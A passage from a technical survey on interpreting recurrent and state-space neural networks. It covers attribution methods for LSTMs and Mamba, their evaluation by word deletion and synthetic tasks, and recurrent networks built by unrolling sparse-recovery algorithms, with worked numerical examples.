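L(y_1) = ½ [ tanh(y_1) - tanh(0) ] + ½ [ tanh(y_1 + y_2) - tanh(y_2) ]
```

If y_1 is 2 and y_2 is -1, the shares are 1.244 and -0.482, which add up to tanh(1), or 0.762. The same method divides the outputs of the sigmoid gates.

Each gate and candidate is now a sum of terms from the phrase, from the rest of the text and from the network's constants. Multiplying the input gate by the candidate gives nine kinds of product, which the method assigns as follows:

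| | Candidate: phrase | Candidate: rest | Candidate: constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gate: phrase** | β | γ | β |
| **Gate: rest** | γ | γ | γ |
| **Gate: constant** | β | γ | γ |

The forget gate works similarly. The phrase's own gate terms and the constant determine how much of its old cell contents remains credited to the phrase. Any effect of other words on those contents goes to γ.

#### "Not good" in one cell

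Suppose an empty cell reads "good" just after "not". The input gate is 0.8 from its constant and -0.6 from "not", which makes 0.2. The candidate is 0.9, all of it from "good". The cell therefore stores 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, which is the sum of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and -0.6 × 0.9 = -0.54. The split depends on the chosen phrase:

| Chosen phrase | Phrase part β | Remainder γ |
|---|---|---|
| not | 0 | 0.18 |
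| good | 0.72 | -0.54 |
| not good | 0.18 | 0 |

The two single-word scores add up to 0.72, four times the 0.18 that the cell stores. The difference, -0.54, belongs to neither word alone. Murdoch and colleagues calculate it by subtracting both word scores from the phrase's score (0.18 - 0 - 0.72 = -0.54). Relevance propagation would give 0.18 to "good" and nothing to "not" for this product, so its scores have the right total but don't show why that total is small.

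In a real network, "not" also affects the verdict through other routes. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) averaged the relevances over 213 negated positive phrases that an LSTM classified as negative. The negator scored 2.5 in favour of that verdict and the positive word scored -1.4. The signs are sensible, but the two numbers do not show whether "not" reversed the effect of "good" or outweighed it. The interaction score is meant to distinguish these cases.

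Murdoch and colleagues computed interaction scores for negated phrases of fewer than ten words. Positive negations such as "isn't a bad film" had clearly different scores from negative ones such as "isn't very interesting". A simpler method, which replaces words with zeros, gave the two groups overlapping scores around zero.

The method does not fully separate a phrase from its context. Murdoch and colleagues left the output gate unsplit because splitting it did not improve their results, so other words can still change a phrase's β through that gate. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) identifies another source of error in how the method divides credit between a phrase and its interactions.

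### Deleting words

If an attribution is right, deleting the words it identifies as supporting a verdict should change that verdict. Arras and colleagues tested this in 2017 with a bidirectional LSTM that sorted film-review sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Its accuracy was only 46.3%, which left many errors to examine. They used the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words and scored how strongly each word supported or opposed the true class. They deleted the highest-scoring words first from correctly classified sentences, which should cause errors, and the lowest-scoring words first from misclassified sentences, which should correct errors.

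The 2019 study repeated the test with more methods and up to three deletions per sentence. One of these methods, occlusion, replaces a word's vector with zeros and records how far the class score or probability falls. The results below are changes in accuracy, scaled so that random deletion is 0 and occlusion by probability is 100:

| Method | Correct sentences, highest scores first | Misclassified sentences, lowest scores first |
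|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 35 | -18 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Relevance propagation | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, by score | 96 | 50 |
| Occlusion, by probability | 100 | 100 |

Gradient saliency did worse than random deletion on the misclassified sentences because it gives its lowest scores to words such as "of", which hardly affect the verdict. Occlusion has an advantage because it is almost the same operation as the deletion test. Relevance propagation comes close to occlusion on the correctly classified sentences and needs only one forward and one backward pass, whereas occlusion needs a separate pass for every word.

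The rule for dividing relevance between gate and source matters a great deal. When Arras and colleagues split relevance equally between the two, the results fell to -3 and 3, no better than random deletion.

### Agreement with labelled phrases

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank labels phrases inside each sentence as well as the sentence itself. Murdoch and colleagues looked for reviews containing a phrase whose sentiment was opposite to the review's and whose length was one third to two thirds of the review's. One example begins by praising an actress and ends by criticising her choice of roles. They compared the scores of the positive and negative phrases using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 when the scores are not separated in the expected direction and 1 when they are completely separated.

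Contextual decomposition scored 0.74, gradient × input 0.61, and leaving out the phrase 0.58. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, scored 0.33 and gave 87% of the positive phrases a negative score. For single words, Murdoch and colleagues compared each method's scores with the weights of a bag-of-words classifier. On the Stanford data, the correlation was 0.76 for contextual decomposition and 0.72 for integrated gradients. On Yelp, it was 0.52 for contextual decomposition and 0.56 for an older way of decomposing the cell state.

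Arras and colleagues object that both comparisons ignore context. People label "my favorite" as positive, but in "used to be my favorite" the same words may help the network reach a negative verdict. A method that correctly reported this would be rated lower for disagreeing with the label. High agreement therefore shows that the method's scores match human judgements of the phrases, which is weaker evidence about what the network computed.

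### Can a convincing heat map be wrong?

Researchers distinguish plausible explanations, which look right to people, from faithful ones, which reflect the network's computation. A heat map made from a sentiment dictionary, with "wonderful" in red and "awful" in blue, would look convincing even though it didn't use the network. A basic check of faithfulness is to randomise the network's weights and recompute the scores. If the heat map hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the network learned.

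Another reply is to use a task with a known answer. Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit to find two marked numbers in a sequence and add them, or to subtract the second from the first. For subtraction, the relevance of the first number should rise with its value, the relevance of the second should fall, and all other inputs should have none. These are averages over 50 networks:

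| Method | Correlation with first number (ideal 1) | Correlation with second number (ideal -1) | Relevance on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.979 | -0.988 | 98.3% |
| Relevance propagation | 0.985 | -0.993 | 99.3% |
| Occlusion | 0.990 | -0.690 | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | -0.259 | -0.500 | 49.4% |

All four methods were almost perfect on addition, which does not depend on order. Contextual decomposition failed on subtraction, where the gates have to record which number came first. Arras and colleagues suggest that its approximation breaks down when gates are close to 0 or 1. They attribute occlusion's failure to the fact that the network had not been trained on sequences with a marked number missing.

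Arras and colleagues call the arithmetic test necessary but not sufficient, and their results support this. Gradient × input passes it easily but does much worse than relevance propagation in the deletion test. Contextual decomposition performed poorly in a one-unit network, so its negation scores in a network with 168 units need a test that does not rely on human labels, although they may still be correct.

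Heat maps can still suggest useful experiments. The same study's LSTM misclassified "it never fails to engage us", and relevance propagation gave "fails" a strong score and "never" almost none. The researchers then tried shorter sentences. The network correctly classified "never engages us" as negative, so it could use "never" in a simple sentence. They suggest that the strong sentiment of "fails" outweighed "never", although the network may also be unable to combine two negations.

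### Attribution in Mamba

Mamba belongs to the state-space models, which update their state by multiplication and addition:

```
h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t
y_t = C_t h_t
```

A_t, B_t and C_t depend on the input, so they act much like gates. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) found three places where gradient × input breaks the rule that relevance must add up to the output: the state update, the activation function SiLU(x) = x σ(x), and a later product of two signals. For a product ab, gradient × input assigns ab to each factor and so counts it twice.

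MambaLRP treats A_t, B_t, C_t and σ(x) as constants and halves the relevance that passes back through the product. Gradient × input on this modified network then gives the word scores. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the word scores by deleting words and recording the class score. They took the area under the curve when the least relevant words were deleted first and subtracted the area when the most relevant were deleted first. On film reviews, with a Mamba model of 1.4 billion parameters, MambaLRP scored 1.248, relevance propagation without the new rules 0.961, and gradient × input -0.106. In a separate comparison, removing the rule for the state update lowered this score the most, from 1.978 to 0.577.

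Treating A_t and B_t as constants has the same drawback as giving LSTM gates no relevance. If "not" works by changing how strongly the next word enters the state, neither method credits it for that effect.

Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, instead break each output into contributions from earlier tokens. Within the recurrence, token j contributes this much to output i:

```
C_i A_i A_(i-1) ... A_(j+1) B_j x_j
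```

The decomposition is only approximate for a full Mamba layer, because each x_j has already passed through a step that mixes neighbouring tokens and applies SiLU. Pitorro and Treviso removed this SiLU and continued training, which eliminated the error with little loss in translation quality.

LaTIM was tested on small models trained to repeat a string of 50 tokens, where each output should depend on the matching input or its immediate neighbours. In Mamba-2, LaTIM's best version had an average precision of 0.86, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.49 for a method that treats the recurrence as a form of attention. In Mamba-1, LaTIM's best version scored 0.47 and MambaLRP scored 0.22.

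In translation, the ranking of the methods depended on whether the scores covered one layer or the whole model. Pitorro and Treviso compared the scores with reference alignments between German and English words. In the smaller Mamba-1 model, the error rate was 0.46 for LaTIM at its best layer, 0.50 for MambaLRP over the whole model and 0.68 for LaTIM over the whole model. These alignments have the same weakness as the phrase labels, because the network may use evidence from elsewhere in the sentence to translate a word. Pitorro and Treviso warn that token maps could give users false confidence.

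Work on images and video shows that contributions can add up to the right total without reliably showing how each part affects the output. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) splits the state that a video classifier reads into exact contributions from each token, but the effect on the final score is still an estimate because later layers transform what earlier ones produce. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026), a preprint on image classifiers, assigns part of the credit to the input-dependent parameters. Its scores add up almost exactly to the change in output, but the parts did not reliably predict the effects of intervening on them. MambaLIFT beat MambaLRP in a deletion test that replaced pixels with an average colour, but showed no clear advantage when the test blurred them instead.

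## Can a recurrent network be built so that its hidden state is a sparse code?

The methods so far look for meaning in a trained network's hidden state. Wisdom, Powers and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks Using Sequential Sparse Recovery*, instead started from a statistical model in which every quantity has a meaning. They took an algorithm that infers the model's unknowns from data and turned its steps into the layers of a recurrent network. The network's hidden state is a sparse code, which describes the current input by a few non-zero coefficients. The network reconstructed compressed images better than an LSTM did, but one of its parameters lost its meaning during training, and the test did not involve text.

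### Sparse recovery and soft-thresholding

Suppose that a signal s, such as a column of 128 pixels, is a weighted sum of fixed patterns. The patterns are the columns of a matrix D, called the dictionary, and the weights are the coefficients h, so s = Dh. We observe the signal only through a measurement matrix A, which gives x = ADh plus some noise. If A takes 32 measurements of 128 pixels, infinitely many signals fit them equally well. Sparse recovery chooses among these signals by assuming that most of the coefficients are zero. It looks for the h that minimises

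```
½ |x - A D h|² + λ (|h_1| + |h_2| + ... + |h_N|)
```

The first term measures how badly the code fits the measurements. The second, weighted by λ, is the L1 penalty that Radford and colleagues also used to find the sentiment unit.

A standard solver is the iterative soft-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA. Each iteration moves h in the direction that improves the fit, then shrinks the result:

```
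u     = h + (1/α) D^T A^T (x - A D h)
new h = soft(u, λ/α)
soft(u, b) = sign(u) × max(|u| - b, 0)
```

A larger α means a smaller step. Soft-thresholding moves each coefficient towards zero by b, or sets it to zero if its magnitude is less than b. With b = 0.1, 0.9 becomes 0.8 and 0.05 becomes 0.

This operation comes from the L1 penalty. For a single coefficient, the shrinking step minimises ½(h - u)² + b|h|. To the right of zero, the slope is h - u + b, which is zero at h = u - b. If u lies between -b and b, the function falls towards h = 0 from both sides, so its minimum is exactly there. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that the soft-threshold is the only minimiser. A squared penalty would instead divide every coefficient by a constant and leave none at exactly zero.

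### From a solver to a network

A small example shows how slowly ISTA can work. Let there be one measurement and two coefficients, with x = h_1 + 0.5 h_2. Set x = 1, λ = 0.1 and α = 1.25, and start from zero:

| Iteration | h_1 | h_2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.720 | 0.320 |
| 2 | 0.736 | 0.288 |
| 3 | 0.752 | 0.256 |
| 11 | 0.880 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.896 | 0 |
| Limit | 0.900 | 0 |

The solution uses only h_1, because the same fit through h_2 would need a coefficient twice as large. ISTA takes eleven iterations to set h_2 to zero.

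Each iteration has the same form as a layer of a neural network:

```
new h = soft(S h + V x, b)
S = I - (1/α) D^T A^T A D        V = (1/α) D^T A^T        b = λ/α
```

*Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds* (2018) describes ISTA as a recurrent network for this reason. The recurrence runs over iterations on one fixed input rather than over the items of a sequence. Writing out a fixed number of iterations as separate layers is called unrolling or unfolding. Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun unrolled ISTA in 2010 and trained S, V and b on data. The resulting network, LISTA, can match the accuracy of ISTA with far fewer iterations.

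Training can also make the weights lose their meaning. In the example, a single layer with V = (1, 0) and b = 0.1 gives the exact solution for every x. The solver's V is proportional to (1, 0.5), the strengths of the two dictionary patterns in the measurement. The single layer is faster, but its weights don't contain the 0.5, so nobody could recover the dictionary from them.

### The SISTA-RNN

Wisdom and colleagues extended sparse recovery to sequences by assuming that each signal resembles a prediction from the one before it. Their model has two parts:

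```
x_t = A D h_t + noise of variance σ²
p(h_t | h_(t-1)) ∝ exp( -ν_1 Σ_n |h_(t,n)| - (ν_2/2) |D h_t - F D h_(t-1)|² )
```

The matrix F predicts the current signal from the previous one. A large ν_1 makes the code sparser, and a large ν_2 keeps the signal closer to the prediction. Taking the negative logarithm, multiplying by σ² and fixing the estimate ĥ_(t-1) from the previous step gives the function to minimise at step t:

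```
½ |x_t - A D h|² + λ_1 Σ_n |h_n| + (λ_2/2) |D h - F D ĥ_(t-1)|²
```

Here λ_1 = σ²ν_1 and λ_2 = σ²ν_2. (The paper has an extra factor of 2 in both, which does not affect the argument.) The sequential version of ISTA, called SISTA, starts from the predicted code and runs K iterations:

```
P       = D^T F D
h^(0)   = P ĥ_(t-1)
h^(k)   = soft( S h^(k-1) + V x_t + (λ_2/α) P ĥ_(t-1), λ_1/α )
S       = I - (1/α) D^T (A^T A + λ_2 I) D
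V       = (1/α) D^T A^T
ĥ_t     = h^(K)
```

The output is the reconstructed signal D ĥ_t. Unrolling the K iterations at every time step gives a recurrent network with K layers, which Wisdom and colleagues named the SISTA-RNN. Its weights on the previous state are

```
layer 1:        W_1 = P - (1/α) D^T (A^T A + λ_2 I) D P + (λ_2/α) P
later layers:   W_k = (λ_2/α) P
```

In an ordinary stacked network, only the bottom layer receives the input x_t, and each layer receives its own previous state. In the SISTA-RNN, every layer receives both x_t and the top layer's previous state, because that state is the finished estimate.

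#### One coefficient worked by hand

Let A, D and F all be 1, with α = 2, λ_1 = 0.2 and λ_2 = 1. Then S is 0, and a single layer computes

```
h_t = soft( (x_t + h_(t-1)) / 2, 0.1 )
```

Starting from a state of 0.8, an input of 1 followed by three zeros gives:

| Input | Previous state | Average of the two | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
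| 0 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0 |

These values minimise ½(x - h)² + 0.2|h| + ½(h - p)², where p is the previous state. For positive h the slope is 2h - x - p + 0.2, which is zero at h = (x + p - 0.2)/2. This gives 0.8, 0.3 and 0.05 in the first three rows. In the last row it gives a negative number, so the formula does not apply, since it holds only for positive h. The slope there is 0.15 just to the right of zero and -0.25 just to the left, so the minimum is at zero. One layer is enough here because α equals the curvature of the squared terms. With many coefficients, reaching the minimum generally takes more layers.

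Each value is the best one given the previous estimate, but the values together are not necessarily the best sequence. If we choose the first two states together, knowing that the second input is 0, the minimum is at 0.6 and 0.2 instead of 0.8 and 0.3. *Building Recurrent Networks by Unfolding Iterative Thresholding for Sequential Sparse Recovery* (Wisdom, Powers and colleagues, 2017) gives speed as the reason for working step by step, since the network can produce an estimate as soon as each input arrives. But the network can never use later inputs to revise an earlier state.

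The worked case also shows how the parameters set the network's memory. For general λ_2, with α = 1 + λ_2, a positive state keeps the fraction λ_2/(1 + λ_2) of its old value and loses a further λ_1/(1 + λ_2) at each step without input. With λ_2 = 99 and λ_1 still 0.2, a state of 0.8 takes about 160 such steps to reach zero, but the weight on new input is only 0.01. An LSTM's gates can adjust this balance at each step, but in the SISTA-RNN λ_2 is the same for every input.

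### Reconstructing photographs column by column

Wisdom and colleagues tested the network on photographs from the Caltech-256 collection, converted to greyscale and resized to 128 by 128 pixels. They treated each column as one time step, so a photograph is a sequence of 128 signals. The network received 32 random measurements of each column and had to reconstruct all 128 pixels. The dictionary initially contained wavelets, which are short wave-like patterns at several scales, and F was initially the identity matrix, since neighbouring columns tend to look alike. They used 24,485 images for training and 3,061 for testing.

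The experiments compared the SISTA-RNN with an LSTM and with an ordinary stacked network that also used soft-thresholding. All three networks had three layers and were trained to minimise the squared error against the original images. The untrained methods solved an optimisation problem for each image. The table combines the results from 2016 and 2017. PSNR measures image quality on a logarithmic scale, where an increase of 10 decibels means a tenfold smaller squared error.

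| Method | Mean squared error | PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| SISTA, 3 iterations, untrained | 4,740 | 12.1 |
| SISTA, run until it converges | 3,530 | 13.4 |
| L1-homotopy, a different solver, given the true first column | 1,490 | 17.1 |
| LSTM | 727 | 20.7 |
| Ordinary stacked network | 720 | 20.7 |
| SISTA-RNN, same parameters in every layer (2016) | 584 | 21.7 |
| SISTA-RNN, separate weights in each layer, random start (2017) | 637 | 21.2 |
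| SISTA-RNN, separate weights in each layer, SISTA start (2017) | 541 | 22.2 |

An error of 584 means a typical miss of 24 grey levels on a scale from 0 to 255, compared with 27 for the LSTM. The SISTA-RNN also trained much faster than the other two networks. Wisdom and colleagues suggest that it did better because it started from the parameters of a sensible algorithm, while the others started from random weights. The 2017 results support this in part, since the starting point accounts for about half of the gain and the wiring for the rest. With a random start, the SISTA wiring alone reduced the error from 720 to 637, and starting from SISTA's parameters reduced it further to 541.

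A reviewer pointed out to Wisdom and colleagues that the images might not contain long-range dependences, so the comparison may not have tested the LSTM's strengths. The paper also reports only one error value for each network, without the spread over repeated training runs.

The untrained results matter more for interpretation. Running SISTA until it converges solves the step-by-step problem exactly, but its error is six times that of the trained three-layer network. The original problem was evidently a poor description of the images, and training improved the results by moving away from it. Shlezinger, Segarra and colleagues (2025) point out in their review, *Deep Unfolding*, that the function a solver minimises often only approximates the real goal, so stopping early need not make the results worse. The SISTA-RNN's final hidden state comes from three solver steps, so it may be far from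 the best sparse code under the model.

Wisdom and colleagues do not report how many coefficients are zero in the trained network, so we cannot tell how sparse the code was. Soft-thresholding can set coefficients to exactly zero, but how many depends on the learned threshold.

### A prediction weight below zero

In the 2016 network, training could change the model's parameters but not the formulas that turn them into weights. The learned values can therefore be read directly:

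| Parameter | Starting value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity weight λ_1 | 0.5 | 3.07 |
| Prediction weight λ_2 | 1.0 | -0.04 |
| Step constant α | 1.0 | 2.02 |

Wisdom and colleagues read the larger λ_1 as a sign that sparsity matters more than they had assumed, and the larger α as a smaller step size. The dictionary and the prediction matrix stayed the same, which they took to mean that both suit the data. Training the network from a different initial dictionary would show whether it learns the wavelets or only retains the ones it started with.

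The negative prediction weight, λ_2, is a problem because it is meant to be a variance multiplied by a precision (the inverse of a variance), and neither can be negative. Wisdom and colleagues acknowledge that the weight has lost its interpretation. They propose constraining λ_2 to be non-negative, as an example of using a trained model to improve its design, but give no results for the constrained network.

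A negative λ_2 also leaves the optimisation problem without a solution. The 32 measurements leave 96 of the 128 dimensions unobserved, so the code can change in those dimensions without affecting the fit. The L1 penalty grows in proportion to the size of such a change, but the negative prediction term falls in proportion to its square, so the total eventually falls without limit as the change grows. The solver would never converge on this problem, and the network gives sensible images only because it stops after three steps.

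The equations suggest why training had little use for λ_2. With a wavelet dictionary, D^T D is the identity matrix, and λ_2 cancels out of the first layer's recurrent weights:

```
W_1 = (I - (1/α) D^T A^T A D) P
```

The previous state therefore enters the first layer at full strength, as the solver's starting point, whatever the value of λ_2. In the later layers its weight is only -0.04/2.02, or about -0.02. The trained network therefore probably carries information about the previous column almost entirely through the starting point. Shlezinger and colleagues distinguish the parameters of a problem from the settings of its solver, which often don't affect the answer if the solver runs to the end. The starting point is one of these settings, because when λ_2 is positive the problem has only one solution, which the solver would reach from any starting point. So the part of the network that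 carries information through time has no counterpart in the statistical model meant to explain it.

The more accurate 2017 network is even harder to interpret. Each layer's weights could change separately during training, so the layers no longer have to solve the same problem. Each layer's weights may correspond to a different dictionary, prediction matrix and sparsity weight, or to none. This extra freedom reduced the error from 584 to 541, but the two experiments may differ in other ways too. The papers give different starting values for λ_1 and λ_2 (0.5 and 1 in 2016, 0.02 and 0.002 in 2017) but the same error of 4,740 for untrained SISTA, so one of the descriptions may be wrong.

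### Model interpretability and human interpretability

Wisdom and colleagues aim for model interpretability, which they distinguish from human interpretability. They call a network interpretable if every component comes from an explicit probabilistic model. A person may still not understand such a network, but they hope it will be a better starting point for human interpretability. They class Karpathy's readable LSTM cells as human interpretability.

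Whether a person can read a hidden unit is separate from whether a statistical model explains it. The quotation cell in an LSTM is easy to read, but no statistical model explains why it should exist. In a SISTA-RNN, coefficient 57 is by definition the amount of dictionary pattern 57 in the current signal. If pattern 57 is a wavelet, a person can look at it and see an edge at a certain height. If it is a learned direction among word vectors, someone must still find out what it represents by looking at the words that activate it.

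Whether a network counts as interpretable can also depend on how it was derived rather than on what it computes. Wisdom and colleagues point out that a one-layer SISTA-RNN is equivalent to the unitary RNN, an existing black-box design, except that the unitary RNN uses complex numbers and constrains its recurrent weights. Nearly the same equations are therefore treated as a black box in one paper and as inference in a statistical model in the other. The derivation is still useful because it gives the weights an intended meaning, so readers can notice when one of them, such as λ_2, no longer has that meaning.

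The image model would need changes to suit text. F could start as the identity matrix because neighbouring columns of a photograph are similar, but neighbouring words are usually dissimilar. Also, as long as the same coefficients are active, each word adds a fixed amount to the SISTA-RNN's state, so "not" can change the effect of "good" only by pushing some coefficient across the threshold. The sentiment networks described earlier changed their response to later words more smoothly.

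The closest these networks have come to language is speech. *Deep Recurrent NMF for Speech Separation* (2017) unrolled a similar algorithm to separate speech from other sound. Its model describes a spectrogram, which shows how the energy at each frequency changes over time, as a sparse sum of patterns with no negative values. The weights still correspond to the model's parameters after training, and the network runs about ten times as fast as the original algorithm. But the patterns describe sounds, so the paper offers little evidence about words or grammar.

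### Sparse changes

The SISTA-RNN penalises the square of the difference between the signal and its prediction, which makes many small changes cheap. A network from 2019, the L1-L1 network, uses an L1 penalty on the difference between the codes instead:

```
½ |x_t - A D h|² + λ_1 Σ_n |h_n| + λ_2 Σ_n |h_n - (G ĥ_(t-1))_n|
```

The matrix G predicts the current code from the previous one. An L1 penalty on the difference between the code and this prediction favours exact zeros, so most coefficients equal their predicted values at each step.

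This gives the network a kind of memory that the SISTA-RNN lacks. Take one coefficient with A, D and G equal to 1, λ_1 = 0.2 and λ_2 = 1.5. Let "(" enter as 2.7, ")" as -1.5 and every other character as 0. Minimising the function at each step gives:

| Character | a | ( | b | c | ) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 | -1.5 | 0 |
| State | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These values match those of the LSTM bracket cell worked out earlier, but this design produces them without gates. A state of 1 stays at exactly 1 for any input between -0.3 and 2.7, so it does not gradually fade as the value in a real LSTM cell does. The example shows that the design can represent a feature of text, but not that training on text would produce such a cell.

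#### The reweighted network

*Interpretable Deep Recurrent Neural Networks via Unfolding Reweighted ℓ1-ℓ1 Minimization* (Luong, Joukovsky and Deligiannis, 2020) makes the L1-L1 network more flexible by giving each coefficient its own weight g_n in both penalties and multiplying the code by a matrix Z. Both g and Z can differ from layer to layer, so every unit in every layer has its own thresholds.

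They tested the network on 10,000 short videos of moving handwritten digits. Each video had 20 frames of 16 by 16 pixels, and the networks reconstructed each frame from about a fifth as many measurements as pixels. Most networks had three layers of 1,024 units, while the LSTM had two because it did better that way. Unlike in the 2016 experiment, the measurement matrix was also learned. These are some of the results in decibels of PSNR, where higher is better:

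| Network | Default setting | Half as many measurements as pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted | 34.19 | 48.70 |
| IndRNN | 32.90 | 45.49 |
| SISTA-RNN | 31.53 | 41.56 |
| GRU | 31.19 | 41.12 |
| Plain recurrent network | 31.14 | 39.34 |
| L1-L1 | 30.79 | 43.35 |
| LSTM | 29.46 | 36.28 |

In an IndRNN, each unit receives only its own previous value. At the default setting, the reweighted network outperformed the SISTA-RNN by 2.66 decibels, which means its squared error was a little over half as large. The SISTA-RNN outperformed the plain network by only 0.39 decibels, compared with a full decibel in the 2016 experiment. With measurements for only a tenth of the pixels, the two were practically equal, at 25.16 and 25.11 decibels. Building a sparse model into the network therefore does not guarantee a large gain in accuracy.

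The reweighted network gains the most from added layers. With one layer it scored 29.19, behind IndRNN at 30.12, and with six it reached 38.90. Several of the ordinary networks failed with four or more layers. Five of the scores for the plain networks, LSTMs and GRUs are 16.50, which suggests that training failed in the same way each time. At those depths, the comparison reflects how easily the networks train more than how well they model the videos.

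Luong and colleagues also trained the network on three standard tests of memory: recognising a handwritten digit from its pixels, shown one at a time, adding two marked numbers in a sequence of 300, and copying ten symbols after a gap of 100 steps. They show the results only as learning curves. The copying task is the closest to language because it uses discrete symbols, but its sequences have no grammar or meaning.

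The extra flexibility again weakens the link to the model. The original problem has one matrix Z, while the trained network has a different one in each layer, so the layers do not all work on the same problem. The paper calls the network interpretable because of how it was derived. Its experiments measure reconstruction and classification, but do not test what a coefficient represents.

#### The generalisation bound

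Luong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much worse the network can do on new sequences than on its training data. The limit uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of networks can fit random labels. For a network that starts from a zero state, their result has the form

```
R ≤ √( 2 (4 d T ln 2 + ln n + ln N) / m ) × C × (1 + Λ + Λ² + ... + Λ^(T-1))
```

Here d is the number of layers, T the number of time steps, n the number of measurements, N the number of units and m the number of training sequences. C depends on the sizes of the weights and inputs. Λ is the product, across layers, of each layer's largest row sum of absolute recurrent weights. With high probability, the gap between the error on new data and the training error is at most 2R plus a term that shrinks as m grows.

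Luong and colleagues say that the bound grows only with the square root of T, while comparable bounds for two other recurrent networks grow at least in proportion to T. The square-root growth requires Λ to be below 1. With Λ = 0.9, the sum in brackets is 8.8 after 20 steps and levels off at 10. With Λ = 1.1, it is 57 after 20 steps and about 138,000 after 100. Luong and colleagues did not penalise large weights during training, because they found that doing so often made the results worse, so nothing in the training procedure ensured that Λ stayed below 1. The bound also concerns only prediction, and a network can generalise well even if its state has no readable meaning.

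### Later work

Research on unrolled networks has continued, mostly in signal processing. De Weerdt, Eldar and Deligiannis redesigned the sequential problem again, this time to use correlation. They argue that unrolled networks need much less training data because the algorithm already contains knowledge of the task. Shlezinger and colleagues take their main examples from sparse recovery and communications. Neither they nor Luong and colleagues test an unrolled recurrent network on text.

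A useful first test on text would use a small artificial language with brackets, where the correct code is known. Researchers could train an L1-L1 network to predict the next character, check whether one coefficient tracks the brackets, and then set that coefficient to zero to see whether the predictions change. They would also need to check that the learned λ_1 and λ_2 were still positive.

Sparse coding has also been applied to language models after training, using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the network's activations as sparse codes. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, shows that these autoencoders can be understood as a form of LISTA. The language model keeps its original design, and only the autoencoder has to be sparse.

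## Can sparse decoding reveal what a trained network has stored?

A network may hold a sparse code even if nobody designed it to, and researchers can look for one after training. This works well for the simplest text vectors, which are sums of known word vectors. In a trained recurrent network the dictionary is unknown, so a sparse autoencoder has to learn both the dictionary and the code. In the most direct test so far, learned patterns could partly replace single memory writes in two small language models, but the patterns changed from one training run to the next, and the method failed in a larger model.

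### Text vectors as compressed word counts

Let x list how often each word of the vocabulary occurs in a text, and let the columns of a matrix A be the word vectors. Adding up the vectors of all the words in the text gives Ax. Arora, Khodak and colleagues (2018), in *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs*, treated this sum as a set of compressed measurements of the word counts. A vector of 200 numbers cannot determine tens of thousands of arbitrary counts, but nearly all the counts in a text are zero. They therefore looked for the x with the smallest total:

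```
minimise |x_1| + |x_2| + ... + |x_V|   subject to   A x = text vector
```

V is the number of words in the vocabulary. This is the L1 problem behind the SISTA-RNN, but without noise and with a known dictionary.

Take a vocabulary of three words, with "sun" at (1, 0), "sand" at (0, 1) and "beach" at (0.7, 0.7):

| Text | Text vector | Total for the true words | Total for the alternative | L1 solution |
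|---|---|---|---|---|
| beach | (0.7, 0.7) | 1 | 1.4 (0.7 "sun" and 0.7 "sand") | beach |
| sun sand | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.43 (1.43 "beach") | 1.43 "beach" |

The second answer is wrong because "beach" is too strongly correlated with the other two words. The error is easy to spot here because a word can't appear 1.43 times in a text. The coefficients of a hidden state need not be whole numbers, so a similar error there could not be detected this way.

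Arora and colleagues show that, when the counts cannot be negative, decoding succeeds exactly when some flat surface (in two dimensions, a line) passes through the vectors of all the words in the text and has the origin and every other word vector on the same side. The line through "sun" and "sand" fails because "beach" and the origin lie on opposite sides of it. The line through "sun" and "beach" has "sand" and the origin on the same side, so the decoder would recover the text "sun beach".

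#### Recovering the words of film reviews

Arora and colleagues tested recovery on texts from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and IMDB, using vectors of 50 to 1,600 numbers. They compared word vectors trained on Amazon reviews with random vectors, and scored the recovered words by F1. Near-perfect recovery took half as many numbers with the trained vectors as with the random ones.

This surprised them, because training gives related words similar vectors, and the standard guarantees for sparse recovery require the vectors to be nearly unrelated. The advantage was specific to real text, and random vectors did better when they picked words at random and used vectors of 200 numbers. They suggest that words which often occur together have vectors that are close together, so a flat surface can more easily separate them from the rest of the vocabulary. In 500 documents from each collection, the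 required surface existed more often for trained vectors, which supported this explanation.

Recovery also depends on the solver. L1 methods worked, but a greedy method that picks one word at a time did poorly. *A Survey on Compressive Sensing* (2019) uses the same task, recovering word counts from text vectors, to compare sparse-recovery methods.

#### What the proof says about LSTMs

A sum of word vectors ignores word order. To keep some of it, Arora and colleagues also gave each pair of neighbouring words a vector, by multiplying the two word vectors coordinate by coordinate and scaling the result by √d, where d is their length. With d = 4:

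```
not  = (0.5,  0.5, -0.5, -0.5)
good = (0.5, -0.5,  0.5, -0.5)
pair = 2 × (not ⊙ good) = (0.5, -0.5, -0.5, 0.5)
```

The pair vector is perpendicular to the vectors of both words, so a classifier can give "not good" its own weight. "Good not" has the same pair vector, but merging the two orders hardly affected accuracy in the reported tests.

Arora and colleagues then proved that a linear classifier using these text vectors can do almost as well as one using the full counts. For random word vectors, and with constant factors left out, the result has the form

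```
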